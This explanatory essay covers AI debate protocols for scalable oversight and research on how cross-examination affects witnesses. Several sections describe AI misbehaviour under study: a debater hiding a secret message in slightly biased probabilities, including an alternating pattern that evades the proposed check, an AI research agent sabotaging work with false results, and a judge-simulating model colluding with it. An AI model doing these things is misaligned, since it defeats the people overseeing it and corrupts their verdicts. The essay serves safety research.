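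This protocol relies on selective reading and on A having to write everything down before it knows where B will point, rather than on questioning an isolated copy. A's written record resembles the written commitments that Barnes abandoned. Such commitments are practical here because the procedure fixes what A has to write, and a machine can easily write a million lines.

During training, people answer the verifier's questions, while the debaters rely on what they have learned about human judgement. After training, the two systems still debate, but no person answers questions or checks objections. The user trusts A's answer unless B objects, so the guarantee depends on B continuing to object when it should.

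### When people disagree

People don't always give the same answer to the same question. If 75% of experts would say that a study has a serious flaw, the procedure may go one way or the other depending on whom it asks. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore give a second protocol, in which each human answer is random with a fixed probability. It works through the procedure one entry at a time:

1. A states p, the probability that the next entry is yes, given the entries so far.
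2. Each debater asks an isolated copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1.
3. The debaters add the two numbers and drop any whole part.
4. If the result is at most p, A enters yes. Otherwise it enters no.
5. B can accept the entry or challenge p, which ends the debate.
6. After a challenge, the verifier puts the disputed question to people many times. If the share who answer yes is close enough to p, A wins. Otherwise B wins.
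7. If B never challenges, the verifier accepts the last entry as the answer.

Suppose A states a probability of 0.75, and the copies supply 0.62 and 0.71. Their sum is 1.33, and dropping the whole part leaves 0.33. This is below 0.75, so A enters yes.

The random draw stops A from choosing convenient results. Without it, if a procedure contained 1,000 questions on which experts were evenly split, A could report every probability correctly and still bias the conclusion by entering whichever answers suited it. A's copy and B's copy each supply a number, and neither knows the other's, so the result is random as long as one of them picks at random.

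Here the isolated copies supply fair coin flips, and nobody compares their answers for contradictions. Any trusted source of random numbers could replace them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use an outside source in a version of the proof they wrote for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically.

Their example of this protocol is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The researcher plans to find the relevant studies, leave out those with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the results statistically. Suppose A leaves out a study and says there is a 75% chance that a person would find it clearly flawed. If B challenges this, human raters judge the study, and A wins if close to 75% of them agree that it is flawed.

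Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long procedure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit this with a Lipschitz condition, which says how sensitive the final answer may be to changes in human judgement. Let M be the procedure, and let O and O′ be two oracles that answer questions z with slightly different probabilities. The procedure meets the condition with constant K if

|P(M gives yes with O) − P(M gives yes with O′)| < K · max over z of |P(O(z) = yes) − P(O′(z) = yes)|

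For example, a procedure that picks one of 10,000 clauses at random and reports one person's opinion of it has a K of about 1. If every probability changes by one percentage point, the final probability changes by at most one point. A procedure that approves the contract only if people approve all 10,000 clauses has a K of about 10,000. If the chance of approval falls from 100% to 99.99% for every clause, the chance that all of them pass falls to about 37%.

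K also determines how many people the verifier has to ask after a challenge. The protocol sets d to 150K, rounded up, and the number of answers is

r = 192 · d² · log 100

With K = 1 and the natural logarithm, this gives 192 × 150² × 4.605, or about 19.9 million answers to a single question. This number doesn't grow with the length of the procedure, but no developer could collect that many judgements for one disputed step.

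Part of the problem is the proof's generous constants. The Lean version uses different constants, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust where the two versions differ. But the protocol also requires great precision. With K = 1, A loses if its stated probability differs from the raters' by 1/600 or more, so in the caffeine example, between about 74.83% and 75.17% of them would have to agree with A. The proof requires the verifier's estimate to be accurate to within 1/1,200. If opinion is evenly divided, an ordinary poll would need about 1.4 million answers to be that accurate 95% of the time.

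The number of answers also grows with the square of K. It is about 2 billion at K = 10 and about 2 quadrillion for the contract that needs approval of every clause. If everyone agreed about each clause, the first protocol would need only one answer for the same contract. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that their second protocol saves human effort only if K grows more slowly than the square root of the number of steps. This rules out savings on many long chains of reasoning in which a single bad step ruins the conclusion.

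Even then, the result guarantees only that an honest A wins at least 60% of the time and a dishonest A at most 40%. Taking the majority verdict from 101 independent debates would raise the honest side's win rate to about 98%, but each debate could end in a challenge and another huge survey.

The theorem also assumes that the honest debater can estimate, at every step, how people would answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems may know less about human judgement than this requires, and ask whether an approximate idea of it would be enough. They also leave open what to do when a powerful system reaches a conclusion but no argument for it is short enough for people to check.

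### Arguments that survive small errors

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by several of the same researchers, returns to the problem of a debater who knows that an argument is wrong but not where the error is. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, gives a probability for each. The prover then disputes one of these probabilities, and the debate continues on the corresponding claim. The estimator can therefore express doubt about the argument as a whole without naming the false step.

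Under certain conditions, an honest debater can win this game with about as much computing power as its dishonest opponent. The main condition is stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not greatly change the answer.

The logic example is unstable because a tiny change in the probabilities of its assertions can reverse the conclusion. An estimator who knows only that one of the 1,024 assertions is false, and therefore that the conclusion is false, would give each assertion a probability of about 99.9%. The dishonest debater gives each 100%, which would make the conclusion true.

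However, some honest arguments are unstable too. A correct proof with 1,024 necessary steps would fail if any one of them were wrong. The guarantee covers arguments with some redundancy, for example where several independent lines of evidence support a conclusion that would still hold without one of them. Barnes and Christiano expected something like this in 2020. They thought a judge could trust a large argument if it was robust enough to be wrong only when it contained many flaws.

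### How much the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and measures how many bits of the question and the debate a judge has to inspect. Its method resembles the contract protocol. The computation is a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose output he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice, Alice's output for that gate, and its two inputs. If the circuit has s gates, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits.

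The same technique applies to the judge's own reasoning. If the judge would normally read the whole debate and then do a long calculation to decide who won, Alice can write out that calculation too, and Bob can point out a mistake in it. For every problem that ordinary debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge reads then grows only logarithmically with the length of the question.

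The judge can't do much better. The value of each bit can send the judge to one of two places next, so a judge who reads q bits has fewer than 2^q places it might look. If the answer may depend on any of a million bits, the judge needs to read about 20. Choosing at random what to read saves at most a few bits.

The paper says that about 20 queries are enough for a question of a million bits, however complex the problem. This is optimistic, because 20 is roughly the minimum. If the judge's calculation needs a circuit with a trillion gates (a million squared), the method takes 43 queries. That is still few, but each query covers only a single bit, while a human judge has to read and understand sentences. The paper leaves open how many queries are needed when the judge has to ask about human values, or when the debaters have limited computing power.

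### Winning honestly while passing on a secret

All these results concern whether the judge reaches the right verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), of Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, ask what else a debater can communicate while winning. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, they study Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol for people who disagree.

Suppose a debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater could use only accurate evidence to prove that it is, but choose the evidence that most suggests neglected maintenance. The judge would reach the right verdict but also form a belief about who was to blame, a question nobody had asked the debater to address.

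Holland and colleagues model this with a secret, Q, that is either +1 or −1. At each step, A estimates the probability honestly, and adds a small amount Δ if Q is +1 or subtracts it if Q is −1. The protocol has to tolerate small errors because even honest debaters can only estimate human judgement. If Δ is below 1/(16d), an honest B will almost never object, and A's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of what the procedure itself would give.

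Over many steps, the bias makes yes entries slightly too frequent if the secret is +1 and slightly too rare if it is −1. Holland and colleagues prove that the information available to the judge grows at least in proportion to Δ² · T, where T is the number of steps, until it reaches a fixed share of the secret. Their discussion gives the growth as Δ · T, but their theorem and its proof give Δ² · T.

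The secret leaks slowly because of the square. With K = 1, Δ has to stay below 1/2,400. If every entry would otherwise be an even coin toss, an observer would need about 3.9 million entries to guess the secret correctly 95% of the time, and would also have to know the unbiased probabilities. For larger K, the permitted bias is smaller and the number of entries needed grows with K². A long computation by an AI system could easily contain millions of entries, but a debate of a few pages could not leak much in this way.

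A challenge can reveal the secret much faster. If A bases its estimate on R samples, an honest estimate is always a multiple of 1/R. Adding or subtracting Δ, depending on the secret, usually moves the estimate off these multiples. The judge sees A's exact figure once B challenges it, and someone who knows R and Δ can work out the secret from that one number.

A debater that can choose between correct answers can send a message without biasing its probabilities. Holland and colleagues describe a search through a long list for any marked item. Three-quarters of the marked items are in the first half in one version of the list and in the second half in the other. An honest search that stops at the first marked item it finds already reveals something about which version it searched. A searcher who wants to send a message can look in one half more often, and every answer will still be correct.

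Questioning copies offers no obvious defence, because the biased reports don't contradict one another and each is accurate enough for the rules to accept. Holland and colleagues instead let B challenge a run of W consecutive steps. The verifier estimates the correct probability for every step in the run and adds up the differences between these estimates and A's reports. Honest errors go in both directions and mostly cancel out, while a constant bias accumulates. The check catches a constant bias of 1/(d√W) or more. An honest A with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, and a biased A wins less than 1% of the time.

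For this check, the verifier needs 192 · d² · log(100W) human answers for each of the W steps. With K = 1, catching a bias of 1/2,400 takes a run of 256 steps and about 11.2 billion answers. A could then use a smaller bias over a longer debate, so W has to grow in proportion to the length of the debate to keep the leak below a fixed level. The number of human answers then grows at least as fast, which the protocol was designed to prevent.

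A could also avoid the check by adding Δ on even steps and subtracting it on odd steps when the secret was +1, and doing the reverse when the secret was −1. The differences would cancel out over the run, but anyone who knew the pattern could still read the secret. Holland and colleagues claim only to limit the constant bias they studied, and say that their check does not make transcripts confidential.

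## When the human judge is systematically wrong

The protocols described so far treat human judgement as the standard of correctness. In the contract example, a clause is acceptable if its readers say it is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow for readers who disagree with one another, but their protocols do not help if most readers misunderstand the clause in the same way.

### Why questioning copies does not correct the judge

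Suppose each person independently has a 30% chance of answering a question wrongly. The majority of 101 people will then be wrong less than once in 10,000 times. If the chance is instead 70% because the question is misleading, the majority will be wrong more than 9,999 times in 10,000. Asking more people corrects for random errors, but when a question misleads most people, it makes the wrong answer look more certain.

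UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a summary of research problems, traces systematic errors in human supervision to people's prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues describe one such bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, as a challenge for scalable oversight.

In the iceberg debate, a dishonest debater could consistently say "the iceberg's displacement" includes the trapped air. The judge would then have to decide whether this total increases when the air escapes. A judge who pictures the ice settling lower might well think it must push more water aside. The dishonest debater would then win without contradicting itself, even though cross-examination had fixed the meaning of the phrase.

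Honest arguments can fail for the same reason. In a group of 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday, which many people find hard to believe. If an honest argument relies on this fact, a dishonest debater can make it the final question the judge decides. The honest debater may save the argument by breaking the calculation into smaller steps that the judge gets right, but only if the rules allow more rounds.

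Protocols that save the judge's time also make the verdict depend on fewer of the judge's answers. In the circuit method of *Debate is efficient with your time*, the verdict depends on the check of a single gate. This is safe when the gate combines two bits, but in a debate about physics or law the corresponding check is a human opinion, and there are no other answers to outweigh a mistake.

### Where the AISI safety case relies on good judges

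A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does AI research in an offline data centre and might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. The developer trains the agent through debate so that honest answers win. The safety case depends on several assumptions, including that the agent doesn't hold back good strategies during training, that obfuscated arguments don't win, and that human judges reward correct answers reliably enough.

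Buhl and colleagues define the right verdict using a hypothetical computation, M, that follows every possible argument and counterargument to its end and asks a simulated human judge to decide each one. M would take far too much computation to run, and debate is supposed to reach the same answer by following a single path. The developer therefore has to show both that debate agrees with M and that M is usually right.

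The judges in M see only the ends of the branches, so they could miss a switch between two meanings of a term. Buhl and colleagues say that cross-examination avoids this failure, whereas prover-estimator debate, on which they base their outline, does not. But M also puts every final question to a judge, and if judges get some of these wrong, M may reach a false conclusion however thoroughly it explores the argument.

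Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training, so they focus on systematic ones. Because a model stands in for the human judge, systematic errors can arise when people's answers differ from the truth and again when the model's answers differ from people's.

Trial debates could provide evidence about how reliable the human judges are. In mathematics, the developer could compare their verdicts with known answers, but the results might not carry over to subjects where nobody knows the answers. In those subjects, the developer could look for known biases, but not for undiscovered ones. It is also unclear how low the error rate has to be. Buhl and colleagues worry that the model simulating the judge might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the agent. They think tests might show that it is incapable of this, because a simulated judge doesn't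 need superhuman abilities.

Buhl and colleagues limit the agent to questions about AI research that involve no value judgements, where they expect less moral and emotional bias. Other biases remain. For instance, a researcher who hopes that a new safety method works may accept a weak argument for it. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

The outline also requires each of the agent's papers to pass several debates before anyone uses it. If each debate independently had a 10% chance of missing a false result, three debates would all miss it only once in 1,000 times. But if the judges share a blind spot, all three can fail for the same reason. UK AISI's 2025 research agenda makes the related point that standard learning theory treats a system's remaining failures as randomly distributed, but in the worst case for safety, an advanced model chooses where they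 occur.

Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every remaining error does as much harm as possible, and argue that the agent could not make enough of them in one run to sabotage the research. They also suggest that people may make fewer mistakes when the consequences are severe. The main argument still needs a reliable limit on the error rate, which the developer can't establish without knowing how often the judges are wrong.

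### Letting an opponent overrule the judge

Buhl and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, letting debaters block questions that people are likely to get wrong. Irving (2025) works out a rule for doing so in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*.

He supposes that a developer has a procedure that would give safe answers if people made no mistakes. The developer may already know some of the questions that people get wrong, and can deal with those separately. For the rest, Irving makes an assumption that he calls G. It says that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ, which specifies how often each question comes up. With H(x) for people's answer to question x, this means:

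Pr(H(x) is wrong) ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ

The assumption limits how many errors there are without saying where they are.

In the debate, Alice argues for a claim and Bob tries to refute it. Irving gives Bob an additional power:

1. Bob chooses a set of questions on which to reject the human answer.
2. A question drawn from μ may fall in this set with probability at most ε.
3. When the debate needs the answer to a question in the set, Bob can replace the human answer with any answer he likes.

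According to Irving, when both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that still holds when an ε-fraction of the answers are wrong.

This protects against human errors because, under assumption G, the correct answers differ from people's answers on at most an ε-fraction of questions. Bob could therefore change every wrong answer to the correct one. An argument that survives every permitted set of changes also survives this one, so its conclusion would still hold if people made no mistakes. Bob doesn't need to know which answers are wrong, because any permitted set of changes that defeats the argument is enough.

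Suppose there are 1,000 questions, each equally likely under μ, and ε is 1%. Bob can overwrite ten answers. If people's answers all support Alice at first, her arguments fare as follows:

| What Alice's claim rests on | After Bob has overwritten up to ten answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 0 for Alice, 1 against | Alice loses |
| A majority of 19 answers | 9 for Alice, 10 against | Alice loses |
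| A majority of 21 answers | 11 for Alice, 10 against | Alice wins |
| Any one of 11 arguments, each with its own single answer | One argument still stands | Alice wins |

Alice needs a larger margin if people's mistakes count against her. Suppose the correct answers to all 21 questions support her, but people get one wrong. She starts with 20 answers in her favour, and Bob can reduce them to ten, one short of a majority. To be sure of defending a true claim even if people get ten questions wrong, she would need a majority vote over 41 questions. She would then start with 31 answers for her and ten against, and end with 21 for and 20 against.

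Some true claims can't win. The claim that a contract is acceptable will always fail if it requires all 10,000 clauses to be acceptable, because Bob only has to overwrite one answer. A loss for Alice therefore doesn't show that her claim is false. In a comment on the research agenda, a member of UK AISI's team proposed that the protocol should detect when changing an ε-fraction of the answers could reverse the outcome, and then report uncertainty. For a developer, a report of uncertainty is safer than a confident verdict that rests on one doubtful answer, but it is of little use if most important questions end that way.

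### A frozen copy that holds Bob to his choice

Bob has to choose his set before he knows which questions the debate will reach. Otherwise he could dismiss any damaging answer as one of the rare errors, much as the dishonest debater in the iceberg debate chose a meaning after seeing which step was under attack. But Bob can't write the set down, because he would need to record a yes or no for every possible question. There are 2³⁰⁰ possible questions of 300 bits (about 40 characters), more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

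Irving gets around this with an isolated copy, as in cross-examination:

1. Alice and Bob receive the main question.
2. The developer saves a copy of Bob, which Irving names Cliff.
3. The developer draws sample questions from μ and asks Cliff whether to reject the human answer to each, to check that Cliff doesn't reject more than the permitted share.
4. Alice and Bob hold their debate.
5. When the debate needs a human answer, the developer asks Cliff whether to reject it. If Cliff says yes, Bob decides what the answer is.

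The developer restores Cliff to the saved state before every query, so Cliff's decision on one question can't depend on the others or on how the debate is going. Alice and Bob continue from the point where the developer saved Cliff, and Irving assumes that both know what Cliff will do. Alice can then choose an argument that still stands after Cliff's rejections, such as the only one of eleven that does.

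The spot-check needs no human answers, because only Cliff has to respond. Out of 10,000 sample questions, a copy that rejects 1% would reject about 100, and one that rejects 1.5% would reject about 150. A cut-off of 125 rejections would distinguish the two about 98% of the time.

A harder problem is that Cliff has to know in advance which rejections Bob will need. Any ten are enough against a majority of 19, but for an argument with thousands of steps, Cliff may have to think through most of the debate before it starts. Irving considered building up Cliff's choices gradually as the debate moves down the tree of arguments, but didn't see how to do it, because the same question to people can come up in different branches. If each branch had its own share of Bob's ten rejections, a shared question might be handled differently in two branches or use up a rejection in both.

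The guarantee also weakens if the debaters have limited computing power, since it can then cover only sets of errors that a short program could pick out. Irving suspected that some meaningful guarantee would still hold, but he wasn't confident. UK AISI lists systematic human error among the open problems on which it invites research, and the six posts in its series on debate include no follow-up to the Cliff protocol.

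### Which questions count towards ε

Irving points out that his rule is misleading until someone specifies the distribution μ. It could be a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, or the induced distribution of questions that trained debaters bring to the judge. These may be very different, because debaters can steer towards odd questions that people rarely face and often get wrong.

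Suppose people are wrong on ten of 1,000 equally common everyday questions, and training leads the debaters to end 90% of their debates on one of those ten. The judge is then wrong on 1% of everyday questions but 90% of the questions that end debates. If the developer measures Bob's limit against everyday questions, Bob can overwrite all ten answers. That stops false claims from winning through those errors, but it also lets Bob block any true claim that depends on the same questions. If the developer measures the limit against the questions that end debates, Bob can overwrite only 1% of them, and most of the errors remain.

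*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives a reason to expect this kind of steering. It argues that optimisation concentrates an AI agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. This can happen without any plan to deceive, because training discourages only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Human judges' average accuracy on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence of their accuracy in debates.

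The developer can at least observe the induced distribution by recording what trained debaters ask, while the natural distribution may be unknown. But debaters choose questions based on which ones win, so if the developer improves the judges' accuracy on the current questions, further training may shift the debates to other questions, and the developer would have to measure again.

In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai raised the opposite worry, that Bob might be able to reject exactly the answers that matter. His analogy replaces the human judge with an imaginary black box that knows whether any computer program will eventually stop. The debate is about one program, but μ gives every program equal weight, so the answers relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of the total and Bob can reject them all. Alice then can't win unless she can settle the question without the box.

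This problem doesn't appear in the worked example because it has only 1,000 questions. With a billion equally likely questions and the same ε, Bob could overwrite ten million answers, far more than most debates could use, and a majority of 21 would no longer protect Alice. Wei Dai's objection assumes that Bob chooses his set after seeing the main question, which he does in the Cliff protocol because the developer saves Cliff at that point. Irving's reply in the comments doesn't address this objection. Measuring ε against the debate's own questions would avoid the objection but require people to be accurate on whatever questions the debaters choose.

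Wei Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε by experiment, since many of the questions have no known answers to check people's judgements against. Irving suggested two approaches. If the developer knows μ, which is hard to determine, it could compare ordinary judgements with those of larger or more expert teams that have more time. This would give some idea of ε but miss any mistake the experts share.

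Alternatively, the developer could raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, and then lower it slightly. Irving admitted that this "isn't amazing", but expected developers to set many safety parameters this way. This method finds how much error the system can tolerate while remaining useful, which may be less than the amount of error people make. If people are wrong on 3% of questions and progress stops above 2%, the developer will set ε just below 2%, and the guarantee will have no basis.

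Roger Dearnaley, another commenter, thought a single fraction was too simple a model of human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or stressed, and manipulation can push their mistakes in a particular direction. A judge might answer a question correctly on its own but incorrectly after reading a persuasive debate about it. To cover this, assumption G would have to treat each combination of a question and the debate before it as a separate question, and the debaters could produce an enormous number of these combinations.

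A reader of UK AISI's agenda wondered whether all human error would turn out to be systematic under a sufficiently detailed model of people. Dearnaley wanted AI systems to study human errors and correct for them, though he noted that the systems would already have to be close enough to aligned to want to do this research well. *Can we trust the judge*, a later proposal, would include cognitive biases in adversarial training and model human verdicts with signal detection theory, which treats a person's ability to tell true from false separately from their general readiness to say "true". This could help predict where judges go wrong, whereas Irving's rule is meant for cases where nobody knows where the errors are.

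### Proofs without an opponent

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, also develop proofs that tolerate a small fraction of wrong answers, but with only one AI system. They think debate may assume too much, since it needs two equally capable systems, one of which tells the truth.

They need proofs that relativise, meaning that the proofs still work when everyone can consult a black box such as a human judge. They quote AISI's alignment team as saying that an interactive proof result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had proved that no relativising method with a single prover works for all computations. If the outcome depends on every answer from the black box, the verifier has to check them all, because there is no second debater to point out a false one.

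Chen and colleagues therefore restrict their proofs to robust procedures. A procedure is ε-robust if changing up to an ε-fraction of the answers it receives never changes its result. They consider this a natural requirement when people supply the answers, because people make mistakes and a result that a few mistakes could reverse means little.

Their most economical protocol for such procedures works roughly as follows:

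1. The AI system carries out the whole procedure and lists every question it asks and every human answer it predicts.
2. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint, which commits it to the list.
3. It proves, by a standard cryptographic method, that it knows a list with this fingerprint and that the procedure says yes when it uses the listed answers.
4. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, and the system reveals them.
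5. The verifier puts those questions to people and accepts the claim only if every answer matches.

With ε = 1%, people answer 200 questions, whether the procedure contains 10,000 or 10 million. If more than 1% of the answers in the list are false, the chance that all 200 checks miss them is about 13% at most. Chen and colleagues prove a looser overall bound, under which a prover with limited computing power succeeds with a false claim at most half the time. Requiring ten successful runs in a row would reduce that to less than 1 in 1,000, but would require 2,000 human answers. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' simplest debate, people answer only one question, because an opponent finds the error.

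The spot-checks in this protocol compare the system's answers with people's answers, so they can't reveal a mistake that people make. An honest system has to predict and copy the mistake. Any protection against such mistakes comes from the procedure's robustness. If people are wrong on at most 1% of the questions in a 1%-robust procedure, correcting their mistakes would not change the result.

Irving's rule measures ε against all the questions in μ, while Chen and colleagues measure it against the questions the procedure asks. A procedure with 1,000 questions can tolerate ten wrong answers even if billions of other questions exist, so Wei Dai's objection that the relevant questions may be a tiny fraction of the total doesn't apply. The verifier also knows the procedure beforehand, so the system has less opportunity to steer towards odd questions. But people still have to be accurate on the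 questions in the procedure, and a low error rate on everyday questions doesn't guarantee that.

Bob also tests whether each argument is robust, because he wins if he finds a small set of changes that defeats it. Chen and colleagues' verifier has to know in advance that the procedure is robust. If all 10,000 clauses of the contract must be acceptable, a dishonest system could change the result by falsifying one answer, and 200 random checks would find that answer only 2% of the time.

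Chen and colleagues suggest using redundancy to make more tasks robust, by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. Asking several people helps with random mistakes, but not with a question that misleads most of them. Rephrasing may help if the wording causes the error, but people with a false belief about how ice floats are likely to give the same wrong answer to every version of the question. The redundancy would have to come from different kinds of evidence, such as a calculation, an experiment with a bath and an expert's opinion.

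Chen and colleagues leave open which real oversight tasks are robust enough for their method, and whether developers could run it efficiently. They also note that the method applies only when the verifier can describe the procedure the AI system should follow. For a task that people don't know how to do, there may be no such description.

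## Evidence from witnesses and jurors

Courts rarely find out whether a verdict was right, so researchers have difficulty measuring in real trials whether cross-examination makes verdicts more accurate. Psychologists instead stage an event, question people who saw it, and sometimes show the testimony to mock jurors. Because the psychologists know what happened, they can count both the right answers that witnesses abandon under questioning and the wrong ones they correct.

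### Children at the police station

*Disorder in the courtroom* (Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne, 2012), a review of research on child witnesses, describes an experiment that Rachel Zajac and Harlene Hayne published in 2003. They took five- and six-year-olds on a surprise trip to a police station. Six weeks later, an interviewer asked the children what they remembered and then asked them four yes-or-no questions. Eight months later, the children watched a video of that interview, and an interviewer tried to talk them out of all four answers, whether or not the answers were right.

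The interviewer began with something the child had said, for example that they had tried on handcuffs. The interviewer then asked a series of questions, many of them leading, complicated or nonsensical, and gave the child a reason to disbelieve the answer, for instance that someone had told them to say it. Most of these reasons came from court transcripts. The interviewer was not aggressive and sat at the child's level.

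Eighty-five percent of the children changed at least one answer, and 33% changed all four. They were as likely to abandon a correct answer as to correct a wrong one. Their final accuracy was not significantly different from the 50% expected from guessing, even among children who had originally answered everything correctly. When Zajac and Hayne repeated the experiment with nine- and ten-year-olds, the older children were more likely to change wrong answers than right ones, but they still gave up 43% of their correct answers.

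To test whether any second interview makes children less accurate, O'Neill and Zajac asked some children the original questions again in plain form. These children's accuracy fell, but the drop was several times larger after cross-examination. In another experiment, children cross-examined within three days of the first interview did as badly as those cross-examined eight months after it, so forgetting explains little of the effect.

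Children in real trials also change their accounts. Zajac and colleagues examined transcripts of sexual abuse cases with complainants aged five to 13, and found that 75% changed at least one part of their testimony under cross-examination. Some withdrew their allegations. Researchers can't tell from the transcripts which of these changes made the testimony more accurate.

### Adult witnesses

Valentine and Maras (2011), in *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony*, showed 22 students a video of a staged theft. Some watched alone, while others watched in pairs and discussed it afterwards, without knowing that they had seen slightly different versions. The paired students recalled the theft less accurately because they had picked up details from each other.

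About four weeks later, a trainee barrister cross-examined all of them, using the usual courtroom techniques. The barrister had been told that an imaginary client would benefit if the witnesses changed their account of four points. Of the students, 73% changed their account of at least one point and 14% of three, though nobody changed all four. They changed right answers as well as wrong ones, and their accounts became 26% less accurate. The students who had watched alone had remembered more accurately than the pairs, but they lost that advantage under cross-examination.

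This was a small experiment, and every student in it faced the barrister, so some of the loss may be ordinary forgetting. A comparison by Kebbell and colleagues (2010) avoids that problem. Adults who had seen a video of an assault answered either simple questions or convoluted ones such as "Is it not true that the woman did not go into the house?" Those who got the convoluted questions were 41% less accurate.

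Leading questions do not always mislead adults. In two later online experiments, with 181 and 352 people, questions containing "not" tended to lower accuracy but leading questions did not, and in the second experiment people did better on leading questions than on simple ones. Participants typed their answers at home, without facing a barrister, a few days after seeing a mock crime. They had already answered questions about it once, which may have strengthened their memories. The results are a reason to treat confusing wording and personal pressure as separate problems.

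### Why truthful witnesses give way

A truthful witness can change a correct answer without forgetting anything. In one of the police-station experiments, an adult who had been on the trip but had not interviewed the children before repeated the original questions a week after cross-examination. The children's accuracy returned to its earlier level. They had kept the memory but changed their answers during cross-examination, probably because they thought the questioner wanted them to. In a related experiment, children whose teachers rated them low in self-esteem, confidence and assertiveness did particularly badly.

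Other wrong answers come from misunderstanding the question. Perry and colleagues showed children and adolescents a short video and asked about it in either simple language or lawyers' language. More than 90% could tell whether they had understood a simple question. Of those who believed they had understood a lawyer's question, only 54% were right. A witness who doesn't notice the misunderstanding won't ask for clarification, and Zajac and colleagues found that children in court seldom asked for it.

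Cross-examination can also make a liar tell the truth. In *The effects of cross-examination on children's coached reports*, Fogliati and Bussey (2015) staged an event for 149 children in kindergarten and third grade. They coached some children to report a misdeed they had not seen and others to deny one they had seen. A third group saw the misdeed and was not coached. Most of the coached children lied as instructed in the first interview. In the second, cross-examination was better than repeating the plain questions at getting children who had lied to tell the truth about the misdeed. But it also made uncoached children take back true allegations, and it made children's reports of neutral events less accurate.

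The effect of this kind of questioning on the overall accuracy of testimony depends on how much of it was false at the start. Suppose witnesses change 60% of their false answers and 40% of their true ones. If 90 of 100 answers are true at first, 54 of them stay true and six false ones become true, so accuracy falls from 90% to 60%. If only 50 are true, 30 stay true and 30 false ones become true, so accuracy rises from 50% to 60%. In the first of the online experiments with adults, people changed 53% of their wrong answers and 32% of their right ones, but became less accurate overall because most of their answers had been right.

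However, a court does not have to accept the last thing a witness says. Lawyers defend cross-examination as a test of evidence, and it can be a useful test even if it makes the testimony worse, provided that jurors learn from watching it. In a study reported in 1988, Turtle and Wells showed a film of a simulated child abduction to eight-year-olds, 12-year-olds and adults, and questioned them the next day. All three groups were less accurate under cross-examination than under direct examination. Mock jurors then watched the children's testimony and tried to work out what had happened in the film. They found the cross-examination more helpful than the direct. Turtle and Wells did not describe their questions, so it is unclear how closely the questions resembled a lawyer's.

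Jurors also seem to take some account of unfair questioning. In an experiment by Zajac and Hayne (2012), a child withdrew an abuse allegation under cross-examination. The withdrawal made mock jurors significantly less likely to convict when the questions had suited the child's age, but not when they had been inappropriate. Jurors are less forgiving of adults. They commonly judge honesty by consistency, and mock jurors who hear an adult contradict an earlier account have typically concluded that the earlier account was untrue. The experiments with barristers and double negatives give little support for such confidence.

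### The witness who is sincere but mistaken

Honest mistakes are harder to expose through cross-examination than lies. A liar knows the truth and has to keep a false story consistent with it, whereas a witness who honestly picks out the wrong man was at the scene, has no grudge against him, and gives the same account each time. The lawyer can ask her about the poor light or the distance, but many witnesses who identified the right man also saw him in poor light. In *Watkins v. Sowders*, the US Supreme Court nevertheless relied on cross-examination to expose mistaken identifications, reasoning that lawyers could question the witnesses and point out reasons for doubt in their closing arguments.

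Mistaken identification is common among known wrongful convictions. *Social Metamemory Judgments in the Legal Context*, a 2025 article on how people judge other people's memories, cites an American register of exonerations since 1989. As of May 2025, the register listed 3,676 exonerations, and mistaken identification had played a part in 995 of them, or about 27%.

The usual questions are also less useful if something has already altered the witness's memory of her own experience. *Cross-Examination Fails to Safeguard Against Feedback Effects on Eyewitness Testimony* (Lebensfeld and Smalarz, 2022) describes a 1998 experiment in which Wells and Bradfield showed 352 people security footage of a gunman. The participants then had to pick him from five photographs, but he was in none of them, so everyone chose an innocent person. The experimenter told some participants that they had identified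 the actual suspect. They later said they had been more certain, had seen the gunman's face better and had paid it more attention than participants who were told nothing, so a lawyer who asked them how good their view had been would have strengthened the case against an innocent man.

Even the prospect of cross-examination can have this effect. In a 1981 experiment by Wells and colleagues, witnesses to a staged theft tried to identify the thief. A mock prosecutor told half of them to rehearse their answers because the defence would try to discredit them. Among witnesses who had chosen the wrong person, those who had prepared were more confident under cross-examination than those who hadn't.

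Lebensfeld and Smalarz tested whether cross-examination could undo the effect of feedback. They recorded accurate and mistaken witnesses, some of whom had heard that their identification was correct. Then 128 people watched the direct examination, with or without the cross-examination that followed, and judged the testimony. Under cross-examination, most of the witnesses admitted that the feedback might have influenced some or all of what they remembered. But the people who saw these admissions were no better at telling accurate witnesses from mistaken ones.

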